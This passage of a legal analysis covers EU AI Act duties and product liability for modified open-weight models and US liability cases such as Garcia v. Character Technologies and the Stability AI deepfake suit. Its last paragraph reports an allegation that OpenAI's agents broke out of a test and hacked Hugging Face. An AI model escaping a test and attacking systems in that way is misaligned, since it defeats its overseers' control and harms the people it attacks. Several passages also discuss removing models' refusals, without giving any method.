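Tencent (2025) states in capital letters that its licence for the image generator Hunyuan Image 3.0 does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. The licence forbids anyone to use, modify or distribute the model or its outputs in those places. This exclusion is very clear, but the Commission might be more sceptical of it if Tencent quietly supplied European customers.

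Suppose a Belgian studio builds this model into a poster-making app and sells the app in Europe. If the model took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, the studio becomes the provider of a general-purpose AI model, even though it neither trained nor changed the model. It can't use the open-source exemption, because Tencent's licence is not a free one.

The studio also has no right to use the model. A company in Singapore could lawfully build the same app at home but would breach the licence by selling it in Belgium. The studio could ask Tencent for permission, but if Tencent agreed, Tencent's exclusion of the EU would no longer be unequivocal and it would probably be the provider. With a licence like this one, the Commission's rule therefore mostly puts duties on companies that are already breaching the licence, so the rule is a good deterrent but is unlikely to lead to well-documented models.

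#### Llama and Kimi K3

Meta's restriction on Llama 4 looks similar but probably has a different effect. Meta denies rights in the multimodal models to European companies, but its FAQ says that a company from outside the EU may sell products containing them there. IO+, a Dutch technology news site, suspects that Meta wanted to avoid the AI Act's compliance requirements. If so, the restriction was a poor way to do it. Meta accepts that Europeans will use these models, so it very likely remains their provider. (Llama 4 came out before August 2025, so Meta has until August 2027 to comply.)

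K3 is a simpler case. Suppose a German company builds it into customer-service software. According to Interconnected, a technology newsletter, K3's licence restricts one key type of use, reselling the model as a cloud service. That restriction is unrelated to territory, so Moonshot is K3's provider in the EU, and the German company is responsible only for its own software.

Even if Moonshot ignores the AI Office, the German company doesn't become the provider in its place. But if the Commission ordered K3 off the market, it is unclear what would happen to products that already contain it, so the German company would do well to have a second model ready.

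#### What a small integrator could document

The Belgian studio could do part of the paperwork. It could read the architecture and the number of weights from the published files, record which version it uses, describe the inputs and outputs, and test the model. If Tencent had published the number of training tokens, the studio could also estimate the training compute.

The European Commission also expects documentation to cover the training process, the training data and the energy consumed. The studio knows only what Tencent has published about these, so it would have to leave much of the public training summary blank. It could adopt a copyright policy for any later training, but it can't check whether Tencent respected opt-outs when collecting the original images.

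Recital 109 limits the duties of those who modify or fine-tune a model, but the guidelines mention no such limit for integrators. Taken literally, this means a firm that retrains a model past the one-third threshold documents only its own changes, while an integrator that changes nothing must document everything. Developers of models from before August 2025 may leave gaps about their data if they disclose and justify them. The Commission would be sensible to accept the same from an integrator, but it hasn't said it will.

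A small firm in this position would probably not face an immediate fine. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers if those fail. The studio would most likely switch to another model.

The rule is severe for systemic-risk models. If the American company in the hospital example had excluded the EU, the French supplier would have become the provider of a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It would have owed a full systemic-risk assessment even though it had contributed about a hundred-thousandth of the compute.

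### What model hosts do

The European Commission treats the developer who uploads a model, not the site that hosts it, as the model's provider. Hugging Face therefore doesn't owe provider duties for the three million models it hosts. It couldn't document them all, but it can do several things that neither the developers nor the authorities can do alone.

A host can enforce a developer's decision to exclude a region. Durner found in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that Hugging Face's pages for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models blocked downloads in the EU because Meta had disallowed access there. The block works on the official pages, but somebody else may have uploaded a copy under another name. A host can also label or delete dangerous versions. If Hugging Face deleted the safeguard-free model that had been downloaded 2.18 million times, it would prevent new downloads from that page but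 not undo the earlier ones.

Hosts also help developers work out whether the duties cover them. Two days after the EU duties began to apply, Hugging Face posted a guide, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025). A hobbyist without a lawyer may find it more useful than the Commission's own guidelines.

Cloud companies have much more control, because they run the model on their own machines. Databricks' terms for Kimi models allow it to suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably suspects a violation. Databricks also warns that the models are not intended to satisfy customers' regulatory obligations, which leaves compliance to the customer.

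K3's licence could give the original developer some of this control back. Interconnected calls the $20 million limit "comically low" and expects almost every cloud platform that resells models to need an agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could use these agreements to require incident reports or checks on suspicious customers. But it presumably wants them to earn money, and they wouldn't cover people who run K3 on their own chips. The EU's model rules don't require cloud hosts to use the control they have, which is a missed opportunity, since a host can see a modified version in use when its developer can't.

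### The 2026 dispute over open weights

K3 appeared in July 2026 and performed about as well as the best American models. American officials were soon discussing how to limit the use of Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of Axios reporting, lists cybersecurity warnings and restrictions on government purchasing among the options. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a government licence. Uko points out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (2026) that downloadable weights make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

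On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published an open letter urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 235 signatories by 2 August. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

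Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like Anthropic from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

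According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the US government had not put Chinese developers of open models on the Entity List over allegations that they had distilled American models on a large scale, though some people had expected it to. Zhou instead describes procurement bans and technical defences against distillation. In November the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). This makes it harder to train new Chinese models but doesn't affect weights that are already online.

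#### Concentration, research and access

The signatories' best argument is about the power a few companies would have if only they held the most capable models. Those companies would decide who may use the models, for what and at what price, and a break-in or hidden fault at one of them would affect everyone who depends on it. With open weights, a hospital can keep its patients' data on its own machines, and a supplier can keep using a model after its developer loses interest in it. Outside researchers can examine the model itself, not just what its developer chooses to show them. The Microsoft letter adds that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

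Restrictions would also hurt smaller firms. The head of the Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Mishcon de Reya thinks restricting access may favour large AI companies without keeping advanced models from sophisticated actors. It would regulate by capability and risk instead of openness alone.

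#### Irreversibility and unreachable modifiers

The best argument on the other side is that releasing weights can't be undone. A developer can switch off a hosted model that turns out to help people make biological weapons, but the same ability in an open model stays available as long as somebody keeps a copy. The people most likely to misuse it are also the ones no regulator can find. The signatories themselves accept that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

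Supporters of open release point to the history of open-source software, in which public scrutiny often made programs safer. The comparison works well for faults that users want repaired but badly for dangerous knowledge, because an attacker won't install the repair. Amodei also doubts that wide access always favours defenders. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

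Neither side wants a ban, and they disagree mostly about when evidence of danger is required. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release to determine whether a model is too dangerous. Waiting for harm can be reasonable with a hosted model because the developer can still respond. With an open model, the most effective response is no longer available by then, so Amodei has the better case on the most capable models.

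David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that an agency running mandatory tests would create long queues and handicap American companies against China, according to Fortune (2026). The queues seem manageable if the tests cover only the most capable models, as Amodei proposes. The handicap against China is harder to avoid. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they would threaten China too. If China refused, American developers would test their models while people everywhere kept downloading and modifying untested Chinese ones.

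## EU product liability after a model has been modified

A modifier that has no duties to the AI Office can still owe compensation to someone it has injured. The European Commission writes that its AI Act guidelines on general-purpose models do not apply to other EU laws, "including on liability". Whether the man in intensive care can sue the French supplier therefore depends on product liability law, which the EU has just rewritten, and on national negligence law, rather than on the guidelines' one-third rule.

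### Software as a product

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive. It makes manufacturers liable without fault. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

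"Product" now expressly includes software. According to the recitals in the adopted version of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), this covers AI systems whether they run on the user's own machine or in the cloud. A warning can't make a defective product safe, so it wouldn't be enough for the start-up in the hospital example to tell users that its chatbot is not a doctor.

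The recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, and a defendant might argue that a wrong dose given by a chatbot is only information. In 2021, under the old directive, the Court of Justice accepted a similar argument about a newspaper that had printed harmful health advice. The argument is weaker for a chatbot because software generates the answer, and the recitals cover software partly because it can cause damage "through its execution". For the same reason, a model's weights probably count as software, although the recitals mention only AI systems.

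### Dates and national laws

The directive covers products that a company first supplies or first uses commercially in the EU from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a substantial modification after that date may bring an older product under the new rules. A model from 2025 and a version fine-tuned in 2027 could therefore fall under different directives, and an injured patient might have a much better claim against the modifier than against the original developer.

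Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries, including Germany, had drafts. Seven, including France, had taken first steps but published no draft, and five showed no known progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) found that Austria's government had still not submitted a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't rely on the directive against a private company and has to use existing national law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

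Countries may not make the rules stricter or looser except where the directive allows it. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but the directive lets countries exclude this defence, and Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to do so. A modifier sued there could therefore be liable for a harmful side effect of its fine-tuning even if nobody could have discovered it at the time.

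### Who counts as a manufacturer

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has it developed, or presents themselves as its manufacturer by putting their name on it. The start-up is therefore the manufacturer of its chatbot even though it never changed the model's weights. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about companies that sell AI agents under their own brand.

A component can be intangible, so a model inside a chatbot is very likely a component. If the model makes the chatbot defective, the patient can sue the model's manufacturer as well as the chatbot's, provided the chatbot's manufacturer integrated the model or agreed to its integration. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or its authorised representative. The AI Act requires the American company to appoint a representative in the EU, and that representative might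 therefore have to pay damages as well as deal with the AI Office.

#### Substantial modification

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as its manufacturer. If product safety rules set a threshold for substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise the modification must meet both of these conditions:

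- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

Neither condition depends on how much work the modification took. The French supplier used very little compute, but it turned a general model into a medical assistant that can give dangerous answers about drugs.

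The condition about foresight could mean that a careful developer shares its liability with fewer modifiers than a careless one. The EU's Code of Practice expects developers of systemic-risk models to consider that people will remove their models' refusals. If the American company's risk assessment covers this, the removal is arguably a foreseen change, so whoever sells a version without refusals is not a new manufacturer under this test. Courts could avoid this result by reading "foreseen" to mean that the manufacturer had planned for a change and made it safe.

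The requirement that the modification happen outside the manufacturer's control is even harder to apply to open weights. Under the directive, a manufacturer has control if it "authorises or consents to" somebody else's modification, and an open licence authorises anyone to modify the model. Read literally, this definition would keep every fine-tuned copy of an open model within the original developer's control. The developer could still face claims over defects that modifiers introduced, and the modifiers would not become manufacturers under this rule.

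The recitals suggest a narrower reading. A manufacturer does not consent to someone adding a component merely by making the addition technically possible or failing to prohibit it. A licence that permits modification goes further than a failure to prohibit it, but a blanket permission to strangers gives the developer no real control over what they do, so a court would probably look for consent to the particular modification. A developer that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers would find it much harder to deny control.

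A firm that sells a fine-tuned model under its own name is probably the manufacturer of that model anyway, so in many cases it won't matter whether the fine-tuning was a substantial modification. That test matters most when a firm changes a model and passes it on under the original name.

#### The unmodified part

Someone who substantially modifies a product is not liable if they prove that the defect is related to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. The recitals connect this defence with repair and reuse. For example, someone who puts a new motor into an old washing machine should not have to pay for damage caused by a faulty door.

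Full fine-tuning changes every weight in a model, and an adapter can affect any answer, so neither leaves a part that is clearly unaffected. A court could still apply the defence that the defect lies in an unaffected part by looking at the model's behaviour. If the original model gives the same wrong answer to the same question, the modification arguably did not affect that part of the product. Hacker and Holweg recommend this comparison for tracing faults, and here the modifier would have to carry it out and prove the result.

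#### Open-source software

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The anonymous user who uploaded the uncensored model probably falls under this exclusion. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, so using a free model does not protect the start-up.

The American company would have trouble using the exclusion. The recitals describe open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared, and weights are not source code. Supplying a product for free can also be commercial, as in a sponsorship campaign. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services is presumably acting commercially, while a university that publishes a research model may well not be. The AI Act's open-source exemption is more generous on this point,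 because commercial companies can use it too.

#### Easier proof

Once a patient has made the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form, with protection for trade secrets. It presumes that the product was defective in three situations:

- The defendant does not disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
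- The damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.

If the start-up's chatbot is legally a medical device and the start-up skipped the required safety checks, the patient could rely on that breach of safety rules.

The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if the patient shows that it is likely and proof remains excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex. The recitals give machine learning as an example, and under them the patient does not have to explain how the AI system works. Hacker and Holweg overstate the change when they call it a far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof, since the recitals expressly state the aim of avoiding a reversal and the defendant can rebut every presumption.

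### A medical chatbot injures a patient

In a simpler version of the hospital example, there is no anonymous user, and the start-up builds its chatbot directly on the French supplier's model, which the supplier sells under its own name. All three companies act commercially, and all their products reach the market after the new rules apply. The chatbot again gives the man with kidney disease a dangerous painkiller dose.

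| Cause of the wrong answer | Start-up | French supplier | American company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the base model | Liable | Liable, unless it can use the defence about unmodified parts | Liable, unless it has a defence |
| Fine-tuning data | Liable | Liable | Probably not liable |
| Unknown | Liable if the chatbot as a whole was defective | Liable if the court finds or presumes a defect in its model | Liable if the court finds or presumes a defect in the base model |

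#### A flaw in the base model

Suppose the American company's model already confuses the safe dose for healthy people with the safe dose for kidney patients, and the supplier's training did not correct the mistake. The patient can sue all three companies. They are jointly and severally liable, so he can collect the full amount from any one of them and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves.

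The supplier can show that the original model makes the same mistake. But the directive offers the defence for defects in unmodified parts to substantial modifiers, and a court might refuse it to a supplier that is liable because it sold the model as its own. The American company could argue that the fault lay in the chatbot's design, for example because the start-up never checked doses against a drug database. The company would struggle to argue that it never meant the model for medical use, since it is foreseeable that people will ask general-purpose models about their health.

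#### The fine-tuning data

Suppose the base model answers correctly, but one of the supplier's drug guidelines contains a misprinted table. The patient can sue the supplier and the start-up. The American company can defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model, unless the court decides that the open licence kept the modification within the company's control.

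Hacker and Holweg conclude that only the customiser is liable in such a case. That is right if the choice is between the supplier and the American company, but the start-up must still compensate the patient for the defective chatbot. It can then try to recover the money from the supplier, unless the supplier was a small software firm and the start-up agreed by contract not to do so. The companies can use indemnities to divide the cost among themselves, but no contract can limit the patient's claim.

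Often the original developer and the modifier each contribute part of the risk. If the base model gives a dangerous dose in 2 out of 100 trials and the modified model does so in 6 out of 100, both companies have arguably contributed to a patient's injury. A patient with €90,000 in damages could claim the full €90,000 from either company. A national court might later divide the sum in proportion to the risk each added, with €30,000 for the original developer and €60,000 for the modifier, but the directive sets no formula.

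#### An unknown cause

The supplier may have replaced the model since the accident without keeping a copy, and the start-up may be unable to reproduce the answer. The patient can still win against the start-up, because he only has to show that the chatbot as a whole was defective. He could argue that recommending a dangerous dose to someone who has mentioned kidney disease is an obvious malfunction.

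He has a harder case against the other two. If the evidence points equally to the base model and the fine-tuning, a court may decide that a defect in either is not likely enough to presume. The start-up, the smallest company in the chain, would then pay everything. It would have trouble recovering any of the money, because the directive eases proof for the injured person and leaves claims between companies to national law. It therefore has good reason to keep its logs and a copy of every version it uses. If the start-up goes bankrupt, the patient may get nothing unless his country has a compensation scheme.

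#### With the refusals removed

If the start-up had used the anonymous user's version instead, it would be the obvious defendant, because it chose an uncensored model to give health advice. The patient could also argue that the American company's model was defective because anyone could remove its refusals. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defect, and the recitals give the example of a third party exploiting a security vulnerability. But the public can hardly be entitled to expect refusals that survive tampering when nobody knows how to build them reliably.

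### Whether a new provider should also be a new manufacturer

Hacker and Holweg propose a "one-to-one mapping" in which a modification that makes someone a provider under the AI Act would automatically make them a manufacturer under the directive, if the directive's other conditions are met. The directive takes its test for substantial modification from product safety law where that law has one. Hacker and Holweg regard the AI Act as the specialised product safety law for AI, so they think its test should take precedence over the one in the EU's general rules on consumer products.

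This would let a modifier assess its changes once and know its position under both laws, which would also help it buy insurance. Victims could identify one responsible company and ask the court to order disclosure of the documentation that company had prepared for the AI Office.

The legal argument is weaker for models than for high-risk systems because the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification depends partly on an earlier conformity assessment, which general-purpose models don't have. The one-third rule also doesn't apply to liability law. A court could reasonably decide that product safety law sets no threshold for models and apply the directive's own two conditions.

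It is usually safe to infer that a provider under the AI Act is also a manufacturer under product liability law. A firm that adds more than a third of the original compute, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, has very likely changed the model's performance and risks. One exception is a firm that becomes a provider without changing the model because the original developer excluded the EU. But if that firm sells a system under its own name, it is already the manufacturer of that system.

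It would be much worse if a modifier below the compute threshold could not be a manufacturer. A firm that trained a model on a faulty drug table and passed it on under its original name would then escape liability. The original developer could point out that the defect arose later, and the patient might be able to sue only the company that built the chatbot. Two firms could also train on the same faulty table, and only the one that started from a smaller model would be liable.

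A court also needs a proxy much less than a regulator does, because it decides after somebody has been hurt and can examine what the modification did.

Hacker and Holweg propose a hybrid test that doesn't rely on compute alone. A scan for major risks could make the supplier a provider, and therefore a manufacturer, however little compute it had used. They also accept that a modifier may be liable as a manufacturer without being a provider, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with a strict one-to-one mapping between the two roles. A better rule would treat every modifier that becomes a provider as a manufacturer unless it proves otherwise, and judge other modifiers by the change in risk.

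### The harms the directive leaves out

The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for professional purposes
- loss of data that they do not use professionally

Compensation includes losses that result from such damage, like medical bills and lost wages. But purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves give rise to a claim. The patient in intensive care could claim for his injury, but a customer whose AI agent made a bad investment could not claim for the lost money. The falsely accused law professor in Hacker and Holweg's example could claim only if the accusation made him medically ill. A company whose servers were attacked by a modified model would also have to seek compensation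 under other law.

These victims depend on other laws, mostly national rules that require them to prove fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

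The professor must therefore usually show that a particular company was careless, which is difficult when several companies have worked on the same model. A 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice gives him some help. The court held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions if it failed to act after learning about them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to hold developers and modifiers of language models to a similar standard. Each would have to take precautions that are reasonable given its control over the model, such as testing it and responding to complaints.

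The compute threshold can still affect liability indirectly. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to use the AI Act's duties as a guide to reasonable care. They also argue that breaking the Act can itself justify a claim in countries such as Germany, where victims can sue over breaches of laws that protect individuals. A modifier below the threshold has no provider duties for the model, so its victims could not make that claim and would have to rely on the general duty of care, which applies to all modifiers.

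Discrimination law is stricter and does not require fault. Hacker and Holweg would hold the original developer liable for a substantially modified model's discrimination only if the original model discriminated in the same or a very similar way.

The withdrawal is still controversial. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI value chain. In a debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the rules to cover testing and development too. The product liability directive does not cover those stages, because a manufacturer is not liable for a model it has neither supplied nor put into service in the EU.

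Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member from Sweden, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the Act's model rules give an injured person no right to compensation.

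## US liability of original developers for downstream misuse

The United States has no national counterpart to the EU's product liability directive, so someone hurt by a modified model has to rely mostly on judge-made state law. The victim can claim negligence, arguing that the developer was careless, or strict product liability, arguing that the product was defective, however careful its maker had been. As of early December 2026, no US court seems to have ruled on whether the developer of an open-weight model is liable for what other people do with modified versions. Lawyers therefore have to reason from cases about guns, car seats and factory machines.

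### What a victim has to prove

To win a negligence claim, a victim must prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage.

Whether a developer owes a duty depends mainly on whether it could foresee the risk, but courts also limit duties for policy reasons. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. The court thought the connection between the makers and the criminals was too remote and worried about how many people could sue. The developer of a model with millions of downloads would surely make the same argument.

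For breach, many courts and textbooks use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million cyberattack by one percentage point. It prevents $5 million of expected harm, so leaving it out is careless. But if nine in ten attackers would simply strip the safeguard out of a published model, it prevents only $500,000 of expected harm and the developer can reasonably do without it.

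Under the formula, developers of open models can therefore argue that their safeguards would not have worked anyway, which is a rather uncomfortable defence. The victim would reply that publishing the weights was careless. That is harder to prove, because the burden of withholding a model includes everything its honest users would lose.

Causation has two parts. The victim must first show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. The developer might answer that the attacker would otherwise have used a rival's open model. Courts don't always accept this kind of argument, but it becomes more plausible as more open models reach the same level of capability.

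The victim must also show that the harm was not too remote. Under the traditional rule, someone else's deliberate crime usually breaks the chain of causation, but not if the danger of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can still be liable if the stranger steals from the guest. Likewise, if releasing a model was careless because someone could easily remove its refusals and use it to plan an attack, such an attack doesn't break the chain.

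A developer will find it hard to claim that it never foresaw people removing its model's refusals. Tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss are evidence that a developer took care, but also that it knew what people could do by modifying its model. It would be perverse if this discouraged testing, but a developer that ran no tests would hardly look better, since copies of popular models with the refusals removed are easy to find.

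### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The closest ruling so far concerns Google, which allegedly supplied the technology behind Character.AI, another company's chatbot app for talking to fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became dependent on the app and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google that October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*.

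The founders had worked at Google, where they helped build a language model called LaMDA. Google had refused to release it publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without the specialised chips Google provided through its cloud service. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license Character's model and rehired the founders.

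In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* and let all the other claims proceed. At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order decided only that Garcia could try to prove her case.

#### Makers of component parts

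Under the rule the judge applied, the maker of a component is liable for harm done by the finished product in either of two situations:

- The component itself was defective and caused the harm.
- The maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

The judge held that Garcia had alleged enough to show substantial participation by Google, largely because of how closely it had supposedly worked with the start-up. She contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. That collaboration was not substantial participation, since most components are made to fit into another product.

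In a passage important for published models, the judge wrote that if Garcia meant only that Character had used technology similar to LaMDA's that Google had made public, then Google had not supplied a component. She compared this to a case about drug companies whose labels a generic drug maker had copied.

Developers of open models will certainly quote that passage, but it may not help them much. Someone who downloads weights puts the developer's own work into the product, which is much closer to fitting a ready-made part than to copying an idea by reading a research paper and building a similar model.

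The rule on participation helps original developers more. A developer that publishes weights and never speaks to the modifier has not taken part in any integration, so the victim would have to show that the model was already defective on release. A developer that fine-tunes a model for a customer on its own servers is much closer to Google's alleged position. Helping a modifier can therefore increase a developer's exposure to liability, even though it also makes the developer better placed to notice a dangerous change.

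Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting the start-up's wrongdoing. This claim requires that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and substantially assisted it. The judge accepted that Google's internal research on the dangers of its models could support an inference that it knew. On assistance, she held that a Supreme Court case about Twitter was different, because Twitter had offered terrorists its services on the same terms as everyone else, while Google had tailored its services to the start-up. An open-weight release is more like Twitter's services than Google's, so a victim would probably lose this claim against a developer that had no contact with the modifier.

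#### Products, information and control

American courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. The judge in Garcia treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned design choices, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, rather than what the characters said. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

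If other courts follow this approach, someone harmed by a modified model would do better to base a claim on how the developer built the original. Leaving instructions for weapons in the training data is a design choice. A wrong painkiller dose looks more like information, so the patient in the hospital example would do better to argue that the chatbot lacked a dose check. It remains unclear whether a file of weights is a product on its own. Developers distribute identical copies of it, as manufacturers do with goods, but they often give it away.

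The negligence ruling raises another difficulty for victims when the model is open. In Florida, a defendant owes a duty if it creates a foreseeable risk and is "in a position to control the risk". The judge found that the defendants' alleged conduct met this condition when they released the app. The developer of an open model controls the risk until it publishes the weights and has almost no control afterwards. A court would find a duty if it assessed control at the time of release, but might not if it assessed control at the time of misuse. Assessing control at release makes more sense, because otherwise a company could end its duty by giving up control.

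A Google spokesperson denied that the company had made the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Garcia's lawyer called the component-part ruling historic. In January 2026, Google and Character agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and several other families, without disclosing the terms. As a result, no jury tested the allegations and no appeals court reviewed the order.

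### When someone removes a safety feature

The traditional rule of strict product liability applies only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. States disagree about whether the manufacturer is still liable when it could have predicted the change.

The facts of *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's leading case on modified products, closely resemble the removal of a model's refusals. A manufacturer sold a plastic-moulding machine with a safety gate that kept workers' hands out. The buyer cut a hole in the gate because it got in the way of production, and a worker injured his hand through the hole. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a defective design, even though there was evidence that it knew buyers did this. The manufacturer had no duty to build safety features that nobody could get around.

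California is stricter than New York. A manufacturer there can blame a later modification only if it proves that the change was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Removing a model's refusals is routine, so the same release could be defensible in New York and risky in California. A developer that publishes weights online can't control which state the people harmed live in.

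Even in New York, a manufacturer may have to warn people about the dangers of modifying its product. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a worker lost part of his arm in a meat grinder after his employer had removed its guard. The court held that the manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn that using the grinder without the guard was dangerous. Developers could easily give a similar warning about fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals.

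Claims based on missing warnings can still fail when the victim already understood the danger. In Florida, that knowledge defeats the claim, as the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida notes.

### The suit against Stability AI

The most direct test so far is a class action over sexual images of children. Three plaintiffs from Tennessee filed the original complaint, *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026), against Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in a federal court in California in March. A perpetrator had used an unnamed app to turn real pictures of them into abuse images. The plaintiffs claimed that the app ran on xAI's technology, and that xAI licensed it to app makers to "outsource the liability", Michigan Public (2026) reported.

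In July the plaintiffs added Stability AI, the company behind the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. They allege in the amended complaint that the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on Stability's tools, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Two new plaintiffs, whose abusers allegedly used xAI's chatbot Grok directly, also joined the suit.

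The shift in emphasis from xAI to Stability suggests how hard it can be for a victim to identify the right developer. Tse and colleagues explain that a company serving a closed model can attach watermarks or other labels to its output, while people who run an open model can omit or remove them. A victim may then be unable to prove which model produced an image, in which case the claim fails before a court considers foreseeability.

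The plaintiffs' argument on breach is unusually concrete. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* summarises their allegations about three stages of the model:

- Stability released version 1.0 knowing that its training data included child abuse images. Other developers made modified versions that bypassed its filter.
- Version 2.0 had stronger protections, which users disliked.
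- Stability then rolled the protections back, and "nudify" apps spread.

If this is true, the plaintiffs can point to a safer design that Stability had already released. Michigan Public also cites research by scholars at several American universities that found a later version produced a higher proportion of explicit content than version 2.0. Filtering the training data is relatively hard to undo, but a modifier can still retrain the model on explicit images, so Stability could argue that the app would have existed anyway. Much will depend on how the app's maker changed the model.

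Stability called any suggestion that safety was not a top priority "categorically wrong" and said it had put robust safeguards in place. There seems to have been no ruling on the claims against it by early December.

The plaintiffs' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser say the plaintiffs have asked the court to recognise a nationwide class of people whose childhood photographs others altered with apps built on Stability's models. The proposed class includes people harmed through apps whose makers nobody has identified, so the original developer would have to answer for those apps. The suit combines negligence, defective design and public nuisance with claims under federal laws on child abuse images and trafficking. A court could therefore decide it on narrow grounds that have little bearing on other misuse, such as cyberattacks.

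Other cases have moved faster but involve developers' own systems. In September, a judge refused to pause or transfer a separate class action by women over Grok deepfakes (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). That month, a public interest law group also sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's own agents allegedly broke out of a test and carried out the hack, so no outside modifier was involved.

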